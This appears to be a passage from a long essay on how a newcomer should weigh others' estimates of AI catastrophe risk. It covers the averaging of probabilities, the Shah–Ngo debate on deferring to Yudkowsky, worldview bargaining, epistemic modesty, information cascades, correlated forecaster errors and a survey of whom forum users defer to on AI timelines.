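Whether to average probabilities or log-odds depends on why people disagree. If Ines thinks there is a one in ten chance that the pessimist has seen something everybody else missed, and that otherwise he is mistaken, then averaging the probabilities is exactly right. If she thinks everyone has the same evidence but misjudges its strength by different amounts, averaging log-odds makes more sense. Yudkowsky's disagreement with Garfinkel looks more like the first case, which favours averaging the probabilities.

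Both rules can fail badly. Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) gives an example, credited to Hal Finney, in which two coins are tossed out of sight and both land heads. One person learns how the first coin landed, another learns how the second did, and each correctly reports a 50 per cent chance that both are heads. Either average is still 50 per cent. But anyone who had seen tails would have said zero, so once the two hear each other's numbers, they can both be certain that both coins landed heads. Ines therefore needs to know what an estimate is based on before she averages it with others.

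### Shah's factor of 10,000 and Ngo's factor of two

Ngo had commented on Garfinkel's post that deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and much less so for settling exact probabilities. Shah thought this was true for researchers but not for people who have to make decisions now. He gave four examples of such decisions: whether funders should move nearly all their biosecurity money to AI, what reading to give newcomers, whether somebody should set up an organisation to solve Yudkowsky's health problems, and whether to work on technical alignment or on a culture of secrecy in AI companies.

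Ngo replied that few decisions are both that simple and that sensitive to the probabilities in dispute. If Yudkowsky's probabilities for his biggest claims were twice as high as they should be, his forecasting score would suffer badly. But a factor of two in the value of an AI grant should rarely change whether a funder makes it, because everything else about the grant is so uncertain. Another commenter objected that funders often choose between strategies that push the same variable in opposite directions. In nuclear policy, for example, every option might make war more likely or worse, so a factor of two could decide which one to back. Ngo hadn't thought much about nuclear policy, but he didn't think altruists in alignment should spend their time on such close choices.

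Shah thought the gap was far bigger than two. He had heard that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at something like 99.99 per cent. Preventing an extinction-level pandemic only helps if AI doesn't kill everyone anyway, so a high estimate of AI risk reduces the value of work on other extinction risks:

At 99.99%: 1 / (1 − 0.9999) = a loss of a factor of 10,000

At under 50%, Shah's own view: less than 1 / (1 − 0.5) = a loss of less than a factor of 2

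Shah thought the same was true of his other examples. Yudkowsky seemed very confident that much existing alignment work was useless, so Shah guessed that Yudkowsky would give a typical set of those papers less than a 1 per cent chance of helping a newcomer become an effective researcher. Shah himself would have said more than 50 per cent. In the health organisation example, Shah guessed that Yudkowsky thought he could reduce the risk by ten percentage points with more energy and better project management, while the rest of the field could reduce it by 0.01 percentage points. That would make Yudkowsky's health a thousand times more important than all other alignment work, whereas Shah considered it ten to a hundred times less important.

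Ngo found these numbers wild and possibly uncharitable. Shah admitted he had the 10 per cent and 99.99 per cent figures second-hand, and said another person's doubts about the 99.99 had changed his mind somewhat. At 99.5 per cent, the figure Yudkowsky gave the New York Times reporter, the loss is a factor of 200 instead of 10,000.

The loss also shrinks quickly when somebody defers only partly. If Ines starts at 5 per cent and gives a tenth of the weight to an estimate of 99.99 per cent, she reduces the value of biosecurity work by a factor of about 1.2, whether she averages probabilities or log-odds. At equal weight, the factor is 2.1 with probabilities and 24 with log-odds. Shah's factor of thousands compares adopting Yudkowsky's view whole with ignoring it, and most people who defer to him are somewhere in between.

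Ngo's more basic objection was that Shah was deferring to Yudkowsky one question at a time. Ngo argued that a funder who adopts Yudkowsky's opinion of how important AI is should also consider his opinion of how much money can achieve there. He understood Yudkowsky to think it could achieve very little. Shah answered that someone with Yudkowsky's worldview would recommend some expensive projects, such as paying relevant people millions of dollars to spend a week seriously engaging with the arguments, or trying to emulate a human brain before anybody builds AGI.

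Ngo wanted people to defer to whole worldviews, after correcting them for overconfidence. He illustrated this with the health organisation, assuming that its value depends mainly on whether a few key claims behind Yudkowsky's research are right. Suppose Yudkowsky thinks this 90 per cent likely and Ngo thinks it 10 per cent likely. Ngo halves Yudkowsky's figure for overconfidence, gives it 30 per cent of the weight, and supposes that everyone else agrees with Ngo:

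Without extra deference to Yudkowsky: 0.1

With it: 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.135 + 0.07 = 0.205

The organisation becomes about twice as valuable, which Ngo called "pretty low".

Shah called Ngo's method "a crazy way to do cost-effectiveness analyses". If one person is 70 per cent sure that the advocates of deworming are right and another is 50 per cent sure, the method implies that they differ only by a factor of 1.4 about the value of deworming compared with giving poor people cash. It also seemed to imply that no project could be more than about ten times better than another that critics liked, since the advocates might be 90 per cent sure and the critics 10 per cent. Shah thought one had to compare two actions, so he had compared Yudkowsky's health with all other alignment work.

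Shah also asked why Ngo had left out the option of deferring to Yudkowsky's actual worldview, without correcting for overconfidence. He said he would lean towards that option if he had no expertise of his own. Ngo answered that neither he nor Garfinkel was recommending it. But as Shah pointed out, Garfinkel was probably writing for people who do defer that way.

Both calculations can be right, because they measure different things. Suppose the health organisation would do 1,000 units of good if Yudkowsky's key claims are right and none if they are wrong, and the same money would do one unit elsewhere. The organisation is then worth 100 units at Ngo's 0.1 and 205 at his 0.205. As Ngo said, doubling the probability doesn't change the decision. But the organisation is far better in both cases because of the 1,000, so anyone who took that number from Yudkowsky has already let his judgement determine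 the decision.

### Letting worldviews bargain

Ngo proposed working out which policy follows from each worldview and then finding a compromise between the policies. He put his credence in Yudkowsky's worldview at 15 or 20 per cent. Shah restated the proposal as choosing a panel of people, giving them weights, and dividing one's resources among the policies they recommend in proportion to the weights. He agreed that this was reasonable and that most of his own calculations made little sense under it. But he thought the weights still mattered a lot, since cutting one person's weight from 0.5 to 0.3 moves a fifth of one's resources.

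They then argued about how to set the weights. Ngo said that ideally you would weight people by how well their past advice would have worked out for someone in your position. He imagined the futurist Ray Kurzweil correctly predicting that computing power drives AI progress because he believes that everything is predetermined and nobody can change the future. This imaginary Kurzweil would forecast well but give useless advice. Conversely, two people who give nanotechnology a 50 per cent and a 90 per cent chance of arriving within a decade will probably both recommend working on it.

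Shah agreed that past advice would be the better guide but thought it was extremely hard to judge. Even with Yudkowsky, whose influence he considered probably positive, he didn't know how many machine-learning researchers had dismissed AI risk because they found him off-putting, or how many people would have worked on alignment without him. He and Ngo scored some possible guides out of ten:

| Guide to an expert's weight | How easy to judge (Shah) | How well it tracks future impact (Shah) | How well it tracks future impact (Ngo) |
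|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs and stated probabilities | 5 | 3 | 2 for calibrated probabilities, 3 for being right about the direction |
| Coherence of the worldview | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Results of past advice | 1 | 7 | no score, but easier to judge than Shah thought |

These scores are intuitions, but they show where Ngo and Shah differed. Ngo thought the biggest achievements often require strong, coherent views, and that top experts are often badly calibrated even when they understand their field well. Shah answered that nearly everyone people consider deferring to is already coherent, so coherence doesn't help much in choosing among them.

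Less than a month after Garfinkel's post, Ngo's *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* (2022) set out the full account. By a worldview he meant anything with its own opinions about the world, such as an ideology, a scientific paradigm or one person's perspective. He assumed that the person deferring can't merge the worldviews into one, usually because she lacks the time or the knowledge. She then follows three steps:

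1. Estimate how useful each worldview's advice is, based on its track record.
2. Work out which decisions each worldview cares most about influencing.
3. Combine the advice into one overall strategy, giving a worldview more say if its advice is more useful and if it cares more about the decision in question.

He compared this to a parliament in which delegates get votes in proportion to their weight and spend them on the policies they care about most. If Ines controlled a budget and gave Yudkowsky's worldview a fifth of the votes, its delegate might spend a fifth of the money on brain emulation. She would not need to calculate a combined probability of extinction.

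Ngo's best argument for this is about a student deciding whether to apply to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. One worldview says she will probably get in and probably regret going, and another says she will probably be rejected but would love it there. With 90 and 10 per cent as the "probably" and its opposite, the sums are:

Either worldview alone: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, a 9% chance of getting in and being happy

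Averaging each question first: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, a 25% chance

Under either worldview, the application isn't worth much effort, but the averaged answer is almost three times as favourable as either one's. Similarly, someone who takes her probability of doom from Yudkowsky and her opinion of alignment research from his critics might end up in a career that neither he nor they would recommend.

Ngo admitted that bargaining between worldviews has some weaknesses. There may be no compromise between two worldviews, although he thought this was rare outside toy examples. People usually have less evidence about how well someone's advice worked than about how accurate their predictions were. Bargaining properly also requires the worldviews to understand one another, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Making decisions using multiple worldviews*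 thought bargaining was "totally the wrong direction". The commenter argued that most worldviews make strong claims about only a few things, so people can often combine them by using each one for the topics it makes strong claims about. That seems right about Yudkowsky and Christiano, who agree on much of the danger, but it doesn't help where their strong claims conflict, as they do about how much people can learn from early failures.

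Large funders face the same difficulty. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving considers several worldviews plausible and is drawn to grants that look outstanding under some of them but not others. It calls spreading money across these worldviews "worldview diversification", a term Ngo also used for his own idea.

### The case for modesty and the case against it

Ngo thought people should usually pay much more attention to their own worldview than to anybody else's, because they understand it best and know how to act on it. Lewis had argued five years earlier for a strong form of epistemic modesty, which gives one's own view no extra weight at all. He relied on several arguments:

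- Adam is 80 per cent sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is 40 per cent sure. They are equally good judges, have shared all their reasons and still disagree. An outsider who knows only this should say 60 per cent, and over ten thousand such trees he would do better that way than by always leaning towards one of them. Adam and Beatrice know everything the outsider knows about their reliability, so they should say 60 too.
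- Adam can't answer that he has seen the leaves for himself, because his 80 per cent already includes what he concluded from the leaves. If he adjusts the 60 upwards because of them, he counts them twice.
- Averaging reduces error. If people's mistakes are independent and don't lean one way, the average of ten guesses has about a third of the error of a single guess, and the average of a hundred has a tenth.
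- Some people are better judges than Adam, usually because they have studied the subject for years. He should move further towards them, sometimes the whole way, as somebody with a sundial would towards an atomic clock.
- Showing that the experts are biased or have a bad record isn't enough to justify ignoring them. Adam must also show that he is better.

Yudkowsky attacked modesty the same year in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*. He accepted Robert Aumann's theorem that ideal reasoners who start from the same assumptions can't knowingly go on disagreeing. But ideal reasoners agree because each of them follows the evidence, including the evidence of what the others believe, and not because they are trying to agree. Yudkowsky thought that modesty requires people to ignore what they know about themselves. Someone who has practised correcting her own biases has to describe herself merely as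 a person who thinks she reasons well, and then assume she is as unreliable as the average person who thinks that.

Yudkowsky tried to show that this rule leads to absurd conclusions. People who are dreaming usually think they are awake. If about a third of the people who think they are awake are dreaming, someone who ignores everything else about her experience should conclude that she has a one in three chance of being asleep. The rule also implies that a modest person should move towards believing in God, since most people do. If she may refuse because she trusts her own judgment about religion, Yudkowsky saw no reason he couldn't trust his own about quantum mechanics. To the worry that any crackpot could say the same, he replied that crackpots can misuse any rule of reasoning.

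Lewis gave theism a probability of about 10 per cent, largely because well-informed people tend to be atheists and believers don't form their beliefs independently. But he needed a good deal of judgment to decide whose opinion counted, and he admitted that in hard cases such decisions start to look like the personal judgment that modesty was supposed to replace. He also admitted that most philosophers who study disagreement reject strong modesty, so a modest person should apparently reject it too. He replied that he would be modest about everything except modesty itself, a solution he called inelegant.

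Yudkowsky does defer to particular people. He once spent about two months writing a script to teach people to ignore sunk costs (time or money they can't get back), although his colleague Anna Salamon had told him to improvise a lesson and see what happened. The script failed. He concluded that Salamon could be right even when she had heard his reasons and he still felt sure his judgment was better, and he became much more hesitant to disagree with her. He says an outsider at the time would have thought his teaching record more impressive than hers, so deferring to track records would have favoured the wrong person. Ines could learn about her supervisor in the same way, but only from disagreements that somebody eventually settles.

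In the comments under *In defence of epistemic modesty*, Lewis reduced the dispute to two claims that an immodest person needs. The first is that experts on a fair number of subjects are unreliable enough for a sensible outsider to beat them, and the second is that the outsider can recognise those subjects. Lewis thought the record of Yudkowsky's community, with one big success (AI) and little else, counted against these claims. A commenter who thought the record was very strong had used it as evidence for them.

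Yudkowsky said he would take modesty much more seriously if he saw modest people outperforming others. A reader answered that in forecasting tournaments, a careful average of many people's forecasts beats almost every individual. Another pointed out that the tournaments also identify people who do better than most year after year, so some people can learn that their judgment is unusually good. These results support giving the average a lot of weight and proven forecasters more than an equal share, but they come from questions whose answers eventually became known.

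Neither text gives Ines much reason to adopt Yudkowsky's 99 per cent. *Inadequate Equilibria* tells her to think for herself and learn from experience whom to trust. Lewis tells her to follow the consensus of experts, and to have little confidence in any answer if there isn't one. He also complained that the effective altruism community and the rationalist community around LessWrong deferred too little to outside experts while showing "agreement approaching fawning obeisance" to a few of their own thought leaders. By Lewis's standard, someone who follows Yudkowsky because she distrusts mainstream opinion is deferring to the wrong people.

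One commenter on Lewis's essay had run an unpublished simulation of how deference affects accuracy. People take turns guessing a cow's weight, and each combines a personal observation with the average of the guesses so far. Individuals were most accurate when that average counted for about 78 per cent of their guess, but the more people deferred, the longer the crowd took to find the right answer. The simulation assumes that personal observations are right on average. Nobody knows whether that is true of estimates of AI catastrophe, so the 78 per cent figure isn't a recommendation for how much weight to give Yudkowsky or anyone else.

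### How a newcomer could recognise an expert

Lewis's approach requires Ines to know who the better judges are. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how someone in her position could find out. He imagined a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and doesn't trust her own opinion of the subject enough to choose between them. A scientist can judge a colleague's claims against what she already knows, but the novice can't. She is more like a juror who didn't see the crime but can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. Goldman wanted to know whether a novice can check experts in a similar way.

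Goldman defined an expert as someone who has substantially more true beliefs or fewer false ones about a field than most people, knows enough by an absolute standard, and can answer new questions in the field. Someone can have a reputation for meeting this standard without meeting it. Yudkowsky clearly has that reputation in parts of the AI risk community. Whether he is an expert on the probability of extinction depends on whether his beliefs about it are true, which Ines can't check.

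Neil Levy's *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) lists five kinds of evidence that Goldman thought a novice could use: how well each expert answers the other's arguments, whether other experts agree, how people qualified to judge expertise rate them, their interests and biases, and their track records. Levy thinks these are good signs of expertise, but that using them properly also takes expertise. A skilled debater can sound convincing to a layperson whether or not he is right. Agreement adds weight only if the experts reached it independently enough, and only someone with detailed knowledge of a field can tell how much its members ought to rely on one another.

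On AI catastrophe, the five signs don't clearly favour anyone. Yudkowsky has had two decades to prepare answers to objections, so his fluency is weak evidence. Other experts disagree with one another. Hinton's Nobel prize might count in favour of his estimate, which is far lower than Yudkowsky's, but it wasn't awarded for forecasting. AI companies' employees have a financial interest in low estimates, and people who have built careers on warning about AI would lose face if the danger turned out to be small. The track records include both errors and successes, but on questions other than extinction.

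Another option is to count how many experts hold each view. Goldman warned against this because followers who would agree with their leader whatever he said add nothing to his testimony. David Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting is often a bad idea but argues that Goldman's case relies on a principle that isn't true in general. According to a review of *Knowing Our Limits*, Nathan Ballantyne thinks amateurs can fairly easily discover that they aren't good at judging which side in an expert dispute is more reliable, and concludes that they should usually become less confident when experts disagree.

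Levy thinks people mostly use Goldman's signs to extend trust they already have to new people. If he is right, somebody who discovers AI risk through LessWrong will probably look for experts LessWrong respects, and somebody from an economics department will find different ones. Both will feel that they have checked. Ines can partly guard against this by giving weight to people from several groups. That limits how much her estimate depends on which group she happened to meet first, though it won't tell her who is right.

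### Acting on a number and looking for ideas

A funder or somebody choosing a career can't wait until these questions have answers. She can, however, work out how much weight would change her decision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ines could reduce the risk of AI catastrophe by one part in a million over her career. She could also work on pandemics, which have a 3 per cent chance of causing extinction if AI doesn't, and where fewer people work, so that she could reduce the risk by ten parts in a million:

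AI: p × 1 millionth

Pandemics: (1 − p) × 0.03 × 10 millionths = (1 − p) × 0.3 millionths

The two careers are equally good when p is about 23 per cent. If everyone else says 5 per cent and the pessimist says 99 per cent, Ines reaches that threshold by giving him about 19 per cent of the weight if she averages probabilities, or about 23 per cent of the weight if she averages log-odds. Under either rule, she should work on pandemics if she thinks he deserves a tenth of the weight, and on AI if she thinks he deserves half. The exact weight and the averaging rule only matter to her choice if she would give him about a fifth.

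This calculation takes only one number from the pessimist, which is what Ngo warned against. If the pessimist also thinks that one more alignment researcher would achieve almost nothing, his worldview might not favour Ines's joining the field. She should ask him what he would advise somebody like her to do, as well as how likely he thinks doom is. A funder has an easier choice, because she can divide her money and spend each share according to a different worldview. Ines can't divide her one career as finely, although Shah pointed out that a community can divide its members' careers. If its members give Yudkowsky's worldview 20 per cent weight instead of 10, they might send twice as many newcomers to programmes based on his ideas.

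A researcher can use a senior figure's claim without thinking it likely, as long as she thinks it important and testable. For example, someone looking for a project can take Yudkowsky's claim that people will learn little from failures before the first critical attempt, and look for an experiment that would come out differently if he were wrong. Ngo was most excited about people acting on their own strong worldviews, and wanted deference to influence people's careers much less than funders' spending. Shah had never claimed that deference matters much in research. When he repeated that it matters for people making decisions now, Ngo said he had always agreed, and that he objected to relying on the experts' exact probabilities.

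The same person may have to form their own view and also act on the consensus. Lewis quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who thinks he should look for the truth independently of the consensus in his field, but that if somebody made him dictator he should carry out the consensus policy rather than his own. Ines could likewise spend her days testing an idea she thinks has a 10 per cent chance of being right, and still use the average of many people's opinions when she advises a friend on where to give money. Lewis would have her tell colleagues both the estimate from her own reasoning and the average. He thought the first was usually more useful to make public, because other people can combine it with theirs.

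## How borrowed estimates get counted as independent ones

Combining other people's estimates only helps Ines if she knows how many separate judgments she is combining, which can be hard to find out. Evan Gaensbauer, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people told him AI was about to reach a certain milestone. When he asked why, they said that smart people they trusted thought so. He talked to a couple of those people, who had heard it from other smart people and from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Almost nobody could or would explain the reasoning. Although Hassabis turned out to be right about a year later, Gaensbauer had heard something closer to one opinion than to a dozen independent ones.

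AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach some transformative level. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022), Sam Clarke suspected that everything the community knew about them came from the same ten or so people, while everyone treated everyone else's opinion as independent. If so, people would think they had more evidence than they did and would be too slow to change their minds.

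### How copying starts

In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed that sensible people can all copy the same mistake even if nobody minds being different. In their model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something. Each person has private evidence, called a signal, and sees all the earlier decisions but not the signals behind them.

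Suppose Ines's colleagues take turns saying whether the danger from AI is high or low, and both answers are equally likely at the start. Each person has a signal that is right two times in three, and anyone who is undecided follows her own signal.

1. The first speaker's signal points to "high", so she says "high". Everyone can work out what her signal was.
2. If the second speaker's signal also points to "high", he says "high". If it points to "low", the evidence is evenly split, so he follows his own signal and says "low". Either way, his answer reveals his signal.
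3. If both have said "high", the third speaker says "high" whatever her signal is. Each signal for "high" doubles the odds and a signal for "low" halves them, so even with a "low" signal she gets 2 × 2 × ½ = 2 to 1 in favour of "high".
4. The fourth speaker knows that the third would have said "high" anyway, so he learns nothing from her answer. He is in the same position as she was and also says "high", as does everybody after him.

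If the first two speakers disagree, their signals cancel out and the third speaker starts afresh. Copying therefore begins once one side leads by two:

Both right: 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9

Both wrong: 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9

One of each: 4/9, and the next two speakers start again

Chance of copying the wrong answer: (1/9) / (4/9 + 1/9) = 1/5

A hundred people who answer this way will almost all give the same answer, which will be wrong one time in five. If they had written their signals on cards and counted them, the majority would have been right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. In the original model, undecided people toss a coin instead of following their own signal. This hides some of the second speaker's evidence, so the chance of copying the wrong answer rises to 2/7, or about 29 per cent.

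Bikhchandani and colleagues emphasised that this kind of agreement is fragile. However many people have spoken, their answers rest on two signals, which together give odds of 4 to 1. A newcomer whose evidence is right nine times in ten has odds of 9 to 1, so she should disagree with everyone before her if her evidence points the other way.

A well-informed first speaker has the opposite effect. If everyone knows that Ines's supervisor is right four times in five, his answer gives odds of 4 to 1 by itself. The second speaker will then copy him straight away, and nobody else's evidence will come out. This happens even if he is perfectly friendly about disagreement. (People also copy to protect their reputations, which is a separate reason.)

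Cascades also happen in practice. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, cite field experiments in which financial professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's incorrect choices instead of their own signals. They also cite cases of patients turning down good kidneys for transplant because earlier patients in the queue had refused them.

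### Where the model fits AI risk

The model fits people's career choices fairly well. A student can see that five of her friends have gone into AI safety, but she can't see how doubtful each of them was. The model also has no point at which everyone learns the right answer, and people would learn the answer about extinction only when it was too late to matter.

A model in which people see only each other's choices fits conversations about AI risk less well, because people in them also exchange arguments. A paper or an experiment lets a reader see part of what persuaded its author. If people can see earlier speakers' evidence as well as their choices, the evidence keeps accumulating and they eventually settle on the right answer.

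Some prominent forecasters clearly aren't copying one another. In *AI Timelines* (2023), a published dialogue, three people who had each spent at least hundreds of hours on the question gave their median estimates of how long it would be until AI could automate 99 per cent of fully remote jobs. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, said 4 years, Ajeya Cotra, of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), said 13, and Ege Erdil, of the research group Epoch, said 40. Copying would have brought their estimates much closer together. But these three are specialists, and non-specialists may still be copying their numbers.

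People can also defer without realizing it. Emrik, another commenter under Clarke's request, pointed out that somebody who hears "AI is N years away" along with some technical reasons may think the reasons persuaded him, when he was using them as an excuse to trust the speaker. He also hears only a selection of the arguments, since the speaker may not know the counterarguments or may not mention them. Clarke admitted he had done this "loads". Ines could check whether she is deferring by imagining that a stranger had given her the same reasons. If they would have changed her view much less, most of the change was deference.

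People who discuss AI risk also state probabilities, which reveal more than a "high" or a "low". Suppose Ines's first three colleagues have the signals "high", "high" and "low", and each gives a probability that takes the earlier speakers into account:

First: odds of 2 to 1, so she says 67%

Second: odds of 4 to 1, so he says 80%

Third: odds of 2 to 1, so she says 67%

The third speaker's number is lower than the second's, so everyone can tell that her signal pointed to "low". If everybody continued in this way, copying would never begin. But this only works if listeners know that each number already includes the earlier ones. Somebody who takes all three for independent opinions will multiply the odds, get 2 × 4 × 2 = 16 to 1, and conclude that "high" is 94 per cent likely, when the three signals together support only 67 per cent.

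### Twenty forecasters, two opinions

People can make the same mistakes without copying anybody's number, because they have read the same essays and learned from the same teachers. Statisticians describe this with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if forecasters' errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Suppose n forecasters are equally accurate, the variance of each one's error is σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ. The variance of the error in their average is then

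(1/n²) × [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

For m independent forecasters it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent forecasters that the group is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With twenty forecasters and a correlation of 0.5, this is 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) = 20 / 10.5, or about 1.9.

| Correlation between errors | 20 forecasters are worth | 1,000 forecasters are worth |
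|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

A correlation of 0.5 between people's errors could mean that half the variance in each person's error comes from a source they all share, such as an influential report, and half is individual. Averaging reduces the individual errors but not the shared one, so if the correlation is ρ, a group of any size is worth at most 1/ρ independent people. Lewis's point that the average of a hundred guesses has a tenth of the error of one guess holds only if the guesses are independent. With a correlation of 0.5, the average has 71 per cent of the error of one guess.

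Ines would therefore gain little from asking more people who have read the same things. If she has twenty forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, adding 980 more like them raises the equivalent number of independent opinions from 1.9 to 2.0. If she instead adds one equally good forecaster whose errors are unrelated to the others', and weights his estimate properly, the number rises to 2.9.

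Cotra's forecasts show how an error could spread when people borrow an estimate. In 2020 her median date for transformative AI was 2050, according to a commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. Three years later her median for remote jobs, a slightly different event, was 13 years away, or about 2036. If 2050 was too late, everyone who borrowed it was wrong in the same direction, and a survey of them would have looked reassuringly consistent.

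The 0.5 is only an illustration. Measuring the correlation between people's errors requires knowing the errors, and nobody knows them for estimates of AI catastrophe. Agreement alone doesn't show that the correlation is high, since twenty forecasters might also agree because they are all nearly right.

### Whom people said they deferred to

*Deference on AI timelines* (Clarke, 2023) reports an October 2022 survey of 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong. Clarke advertised the survey in a forum post, and anybody could respond. It asked whom people deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines. It didn't ask about the probability of catastrophe, and someone who deferred to Cotra on timelines could have deferred to Yudkowsky on p(doom).

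Respondents most often named themselves (meaning their own inside views) and Cotra, each at least twice as often as any other answer. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next, each with roughly twice as many mentions as anybody lower down. When Clarke gave three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, the order changed a little but the overall picture didn't. So on timelines, at least among these respondents, Yudkowsky was one of several influential people and not the main one.

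The four people ranked behind Cotra weren't all independent sources either. Clarke and his collaborator, McCaffary, thought some of the views were highly correlated because they relied on similar assumptions or arguments. They grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano with Cotra's "bio anchors" report, which estimates when AI will arrive partly by comparing the computation needed to train it with that of biological brains. They put Yudkowsky with MIRI and Kokotajlo in a group of his own, but said other groupings were also reasonable.

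The results only partly support Clarke's suspicion about the same ten people. A few names did dominate, but he found more variety than he had expected. He also suspected that some of the less popular sources were deferring to the popular ones, which would mean there was more deference than the survey showed.

Surprisingly many respondents to Clarke's survey reported inside views. Clarke thought people with inside views might have been keener to respond, perhaps because it is "cool to say you have inside views". A commenter added that even anonymous respondents might not want to admit to themselves that they had no view of their own, and suggested retitling the results "Who do people claim to defer to?" One LessWrong user who had filled in the form couldn't remember whether they had put "inside view", but thought they might have. They said they really had some confusion, some disagreements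 with other people's methods, and beliefs picked up from the people around them. They traced much of their opinion to Cotra's estimate of 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo's of five to seven years. This is one person's recollection, but it describes the mistake Clarke suspected.

Clarke also warned that the sample probably wasn't representative even of forum users, and that respondents may have drawn the line between deferring and thinking for themselves in different places. The survey didn't measure how much weight respondents gave the people they deferred to, so someone who gave Cotra 90 per cent of the weight and someone who gave her 20 per cent could both have named her first. One commenter proposed an experiment that would come closer to measuring this, in which people state a probability, see somebody else's, and then state a new one.

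The names have changed since 2022. In a comment on *AI Timelines*, Cotra herself wrote that she defers heavily to Ryan Greenblatt and similar engineers at Redwood Research and METR, two organisations that study AI risk. She thought they understood the conceptual arguments about as deeply as she did and had much more hands-on experience with the best AI systems. A newcomer who averages Cotra's date with Greenblatt's is partly counting Greenblatt twice.

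### Agreement from people chosen for it

Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director in 2022, gives roughly the same probability of doom as Yudkowsky, for roughly the same reasons. A commenter under Garfinkel's post thought people were overlooking this when they argued about Yudkowsky's record. The commenter said that Soares had come to AI safety much later, seemed no less capable, and had reached the same conclusion. Another reader replied that this was weak evidence, because someone who disagreed seemed unlikely to become MIRI's director.

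The reply is right about how little a director's agreement shows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thousand capable people read Yudkowsky's arguments, and that 300 would be convinced if the arguments are good and 100 if they are bad. An institute looking for a convinced director will find one in either case, so Ines can't infer from his agreement whether the arguments are good. If she had picked a reader at random and found him convinced, that would have been 3 to 1 evidence that they are.

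The first commenter answered that Soares's job was irrelevant. He considered Soares one of the ten most talented or insightful people with a detailed inside view and years of experience in alignment research. He argued that people should mention that Soares broadly agreed with Yudkowsky, since they often mentioned that Christiano had talked to Yudkowsky a lot and still disagreed on many key issues. This is a fair objection. MIRI's hiring explains why its director agrees with Yudkowsky, but not why someone that able found the arguments convincing in the first place. Soares has also had years to find a flaw in them.

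Ines should then give Soares's agreement with Yudkowsky some weight, but she also has to count the able people who examined the arguments and weren't convinced. They are harder to find, because many of them will have moved on to other work. If she thinks the correlation between Soares's errors and Yudkowsky's is 0.9, the two are worth 2 / 1.9, or about 1.05 independent forecasters. Looking at Soares's own track record, as the commenter also suggested, would help her more than his agreement does.

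The same selection affects whole fields. Emrik gave the example of someone who asks experts whether God exists. About 70 per cent of philosophers of religion accept or lean towards theism, compared with 16 per cent of all philosophers in the same survey. The specialists know the arguments better than their colleagues, but people who already believe are also more likely to take up the subject. Garfinkel had given a similar warning about people who study AI risk. Selection can work in other directions too. Cotra noted in her comment that some employees of AI companies had wrongly predicted AGI between 2020 and 2025, as she would expect from their incentives and social climate.

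The psychologist Geoffrey Miller described the opposite of deference, in which a community rejects a view because of who holds it. For example, if Gary Marcus says current AI systems can't lead to AGI and nobody in AI safety takes him seriously, people may become more confident that AGI is close. People who all discount the same critics will make correlated mistakes, just as people who all follow the same leader do.

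### Saying where a number comes from

Clarke asked people who hadn't formed their own view of AI timelines to say whom they were deferring to and how, instead of just giving a date. For example, someone might say that she had put her own numbers into Cotra's model after half an hour's thought and didn't know whether she accepted its assumptions, or that she had no view and no idea whom to trust. Anyone who asks for a date should also ask how the person arrived at it. Clarke thought discussions of p(doom) could benefit from the same habit.

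A label is most useful when it comes with a number. Suppose Ines has four colleagues at her own level, and that the five of them have inside views of 5, 10, 10, 15 and 20 per cent, an average of 12. Their supervisor says 90, and each of them gives him a quarter of the weight, as Ines did. A visitor asks all six people for an estimate and takes the average:

If the five report adjusted estimates: (26.25 + 30 + 30 + 33.75 + 37.5 + 90) / 6 = 41.25%

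If the five report inside views: (5 + 10 + 10 + 15 + 20 + 90) / 6 = 25%

The visitor meant to give the supervisor's estimate a sixth of the weight, but he unknowingly gives it three eighths, because a quarter of each junior researcher's adjusted estimate comes from the supervisor's. If the visitor then reports 41 per cent to his own colleagues as his impression of the field, they may count the supervisor's estimate yet again.

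Greenblatt takes some care to prevent this. In a 2026 discussion of how widely people should spread their timelines, he put about a 25 per cent chance on AI fully automating AI research and development within two and a half years, and 50 per cent within five. He said he usually states probabilities somewhat closer to his view before deferring to others, to avoid deference cascades. After deferring, his distribution would be a bit wider and its median a bit later, but he didn't give those numbers, so readers don't know how far to adjust. He also found it hard to separate the two views completely, because he had formed his own by talking to many different people.

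In *The problem of graceful deference* (2025), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a mathematician who has worked on AI alignment, regrets not labelling his own deference. He used to give a long technical justification for working on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. He now wishes he had begun by saying that he worked on it mainly because Yudkowsky did, and also because it seemed interesting and he knew mathematics. He thinks the people around him put too much effort into technical research and too little into convincing the world not to build AGI, partly because they were all deferring to Yudkowsky. If they had said so, others could have responded to one man's opinion, and checked that he really held it, instead of facing what looked like a consensus.

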